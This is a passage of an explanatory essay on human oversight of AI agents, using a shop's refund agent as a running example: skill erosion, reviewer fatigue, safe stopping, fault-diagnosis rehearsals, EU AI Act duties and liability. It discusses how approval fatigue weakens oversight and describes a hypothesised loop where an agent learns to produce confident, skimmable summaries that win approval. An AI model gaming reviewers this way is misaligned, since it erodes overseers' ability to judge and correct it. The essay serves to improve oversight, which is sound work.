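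Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. This wouldn't help the shop much, because its engineer relies on the agent until it fails. The evidence is still thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Both studies also measured how well doctors spot something on a screen, which is quite different from tracing the cause of a wrong payment.

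### Programmers who supervise

Programmers' work is closer to what the shop's engineer does. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed engineers at two points in time, and they described spending less effort on writing code and more on supervising what the AI wrote. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), engineers reported that with AI they less often break a problem into parts, read documentation or step through code with a debugger, all of which they would need to do to diagnose an unfamiliar fault. These self-reports show that people practise less, but they don't show that people have become worse at diagnosis.

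*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) tested understanding more directly by having participants recreate a program with an AI's help and then extend their own code. The study concludes that coding agents raise productivity but harm understanding. Stolze and Strässle (2026), in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, cite an encouraging result for teams whose engineers didn't write the agent's software. In an experiment with 151 professional developers, newcomers found no significant difference between maintaining code written with AI and code written without it.

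Stolze and Strässle interviewed five people who work in software development. One said that reviewing the AI's work by hand takes three to four times as long as generating it. Another could no longer change parts of a system because he couldn't trace why they were built that way. He also described a project where AI-generated changes piled up for months until a feature had to be rebuilt from scratch.

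A third interviewee proposed a requirement he called operational explainability. People don't have to read every line, as long as they can diagnose the system and reconstruct how it works on demand, using logs, diagrams and similar tools. For the refund agent, this could mean that an engineer can explain which policy, data and notes led to any past payment. How much people need to understand depends on the stakes. For a short-lived prototype, they may not need to understand any of the code, but for database changes they may need to understand every statement.

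The sample is small, and the interviewee who proposed the requirement is also a co-author of the paper. The interviews don't show whether engineers who rely on logs and diagrams can reconstruct a system when they need to. The shop could test this by choosing 20 old refunds at random and counting how many an engineer can explain within an hour.

### How oversight wears people out

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. When an agent repeatedly asks for approval, people stop reading the requests closely. They then know less about what the agent is doing, which makes the next request harder to judge. Many start to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do exactly what its plan says.

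Training could make this worse. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of good work, tired reviewers will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and the agent will learn to write more of them. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk and don't claim to have observed it. They propose six groups of remedies.

| Remedy | What the shop could do |
|---|---|
| Friction at important decisions | Have the clerk record her own decision before she sees the agent's |
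| Fewer decisions for people | Let software check dates and limits, and show the clerk batches of claims that need judgement |
| Measuring the oversight | Plant known errors among the claims and count how many she catches |
| Training and practice | Have her decide some claims every week without the agent |
| Workload | Give her breaks and rotate her between tasks |
| Role design | Choose a reviewer who gains nothing when the agent's decisions go through |

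They drew most of these ideas from research on other kinds of automation, and their paper doesn't test how well the ideas work for agents. Some have obvious drawbacks. People may dislike a system that slows them down, and measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. A clerk whose manager tracks her review times can wait a minute before she clicks "approve".

Bainbridge warns against making a computer fail more often just to keep operators alert, because operators will stop trusting it. If the shop plants errors, it could tell its clerks that some errors are planted, reveal each one afterwards and publish the agent's real error rate separately.

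Some people expect the problem to fade as users get used to agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people a result to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This is a reasonable argument that adapting is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Regular practice seems worthwhile either way, since it takes only a few hours of a shop clerk's time.

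### Stopping the agent halfway

To intervene, a person needs an alert, enough context to understand it, the authority to act, enough time and a safe state to leave the process in. If one of these is missing, the others may be useless. For example, OpenAI's staff had an alert in June 2026, but they didn't understand what the agents' messages could lead to and let the test continue. Herrmann recommends an interface that shows the relevant part of the process, suggests possible steps and makes each intervention easy to start, end and revise.

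Suppose an alarm at 2:00 p.m. alerts the shop's engineer that the agent is approving nearly every late claim. She sees that someone replaced the policy file at 1:30. The shop's rules let her stop payments without asking a manager, so she does. At that moment, 40 claims are open.

| State of the claim | Number | What she should do |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 22 | Hold it |
| Approved, but payment not sent | 9 | Cancel the approval and check the claim again |
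| Payment sent, but no reply from the bank | 5 | Ask the bank what happened |
| Paid, but no note written | 4 | Record the payment, then check whether it was correct |

The five payments without a reply are the hardest to handle. If the agent sends them again after the restart, some customers may get $80 twice. If it skips them, some may get nothing. The shop can avoid both errors by giving each refund a number before the first attempt, storing that number where a restart won't erase it, and having the bank pay only once per number. The four payments without notes could also be sent twice, because an agent that relies on its own notes would treat them as unpaid.

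The stop button should block the payment service itself. If it only sends the agent a message, a frozen agent won't respond, and queued payments may still go out.

Bainbridge distinguishes processes that people can shut down with little loss from those they have to keep stable, such as an aircraft in flight. Refunds can wait a few hours, so the engineer doesn't need to take over the agent's work immediately. Herrmann prefers pauses that end automatically, because people then can't forget to restart the process. But a pause that ended after an hour would let the agent go back to paying refunds under the wrong policy. The shop should instead tie the restart to an event, such as the agent passing a set of test claims.

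### Rehearsing a diagnosis

The shop can test whether its engineers can still diagnose a fault by planting one. A colleague sets up a copy of the agent with a simulated bank and secretly gives it last year's policy file. The engineer on call gets the usual alarm and only the access she would have in a real incident. The colleague records when she opens the alarm, stops the payments, names a cause and restarts the agent. Because he planted the fault, he knows whether her diagnosis is correct.

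The shop should measure these times separately. The agent handles about 60 claims an hour, and a fault that makes it approve the 20% it should decline would cause 12 wrong payments an hour, or $960 at $80 each. If the engineer stops payments after 10 minutes, the shop loses $160. If she first spends 90 minutes finding the cause, it loses $1,440. She should be allowed to stop the agent before she knows what is wrong. Once the agent is stopped, the time to a correct diagnosis mainly determines how long customers wait.

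In some rehearsals she will name the wrong cause or give up. An average time that left these out would overstate her skill, so the shop should report how often she finds the right cause within an hour. Some rehearsals should be false alarms, or she will learn to expect a fault every time. If she succeeds in 8 of 10 rehearsals, the 95% confidence interval for her true success rate runs from about 44% to 97%. Ten rehearsals can therefore reveal a serious lack of skill but not a small decline.

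Engineers who rehearse the same five faults may learn only to recognise those five. Bainbridge notes that nobody can simulate an unknown fault and that training people to recognise faults doesn't prepare them for one they haven't seen. She recommends teaching general strategies. Someone outside the team should therefore choose the faults and include some that aren't on any list.

The shop could also use rehearsals to test whether practice helps. Half of its engineers could decide claims by hand for one morning a week while the others never do. If the practising group isn't clearly better at diagnosis after six months, the shop can spend the time on something else.

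### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty for high-risk AI systems. These include systems that decide whether people are creditworthy, but probably not refund agents.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, which develops the system | The system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime |
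| 14 | The provider, through the design and the measures it gives the deployer | People can understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, override or reverse its decisions, and stop it in a safe state |
| 19 | The provider | It keeps the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise |
| 26 | The deployer, which uses the system | It assigns oversight to people with the competence, training and authority they need, monitors the system, and keeps the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise |

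An amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed these duties. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as credit and hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts.

A company could meet the logging duty and still be unable to diagnose a fault. Article 12 requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but for most systems it doesn't list what the logs must contain. A log of decisions and times that omits the model's inputs and the changes to its memory might satisfy a regulator without ruling out any of the five possible causes of the $80 refund.

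Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively while it is in use. It doesn't require a person to approve every decision, although it has a stricter rule for some systems that identify people biometrically. A deployer could probably satisfy part of the duty by reviewing decisions each evening, if it can still reverse them. Gaube and colleagues count work on aggregate data over days or weeks as oversight, as well as real-time control of single outputs. But later review alone is unlikely to be enough, because people must also be able to stop the system while it runs. The measures have to match the risk, so a delay that is acceptable for a loan application might be unacceptable for emergency calls. No court has applied these duties yet, so this reading is uncertain.

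Mitchell and colleagues object that rules of this kind contain little about whether people can realistically comply with them. A deployer could answer with its rehearsal results, which are better evidence than a job description assigning someone oversight.

### Who answers for unreviewed work

Outside the Act's high-risk uses, it is less clear who is responsible for work that nobody checked. In its commentary on StrongDM, which bans human code review, Stanford Law School asks who would be liable if a hidden error let an intruder into a customer's systems. It could be the engineers who designed the process, the company that supplied the model or the company that sold the software.

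The commentary also points out that buyers can't do much with an honest account of how the software was made. No industry standard defines a sufficient satisfaction score, and insurers have no category for software that people never reviewed. Sellers of AI-built products use much the same disclaimers that sellers used when people wrote and read the code. They could offer a warranty based on which scenarios they tested and how accurately they imitated other services, but the commentary reports no known examples.

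The paper probably overstates the legal gap when it says existing law assumes someone looked at the work. Under strict product liability, where it applies, a maker can be liable for a defect even if its staff were careful. An injured customer may still have to prove what went wrong, which is difficult if the maker kept no useful records.

A named reviewer's approval does not by itself prove oversight, though company managers may be tempted to treat it as proof. A clerk who has to approve 400 refunds in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If she misses the note about coats, most of the responsibility should lie with whoever set her workload and decided what she could see.

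The greatest fear expressed in the commentary is that when such software fails, nobody will know why or how to fix it, because people stopped reading code years earlier. Buyers could test for this by asking a seller to let them plant a fault of their choice in a copy of the software and time how long the seller's engineers take to find it.
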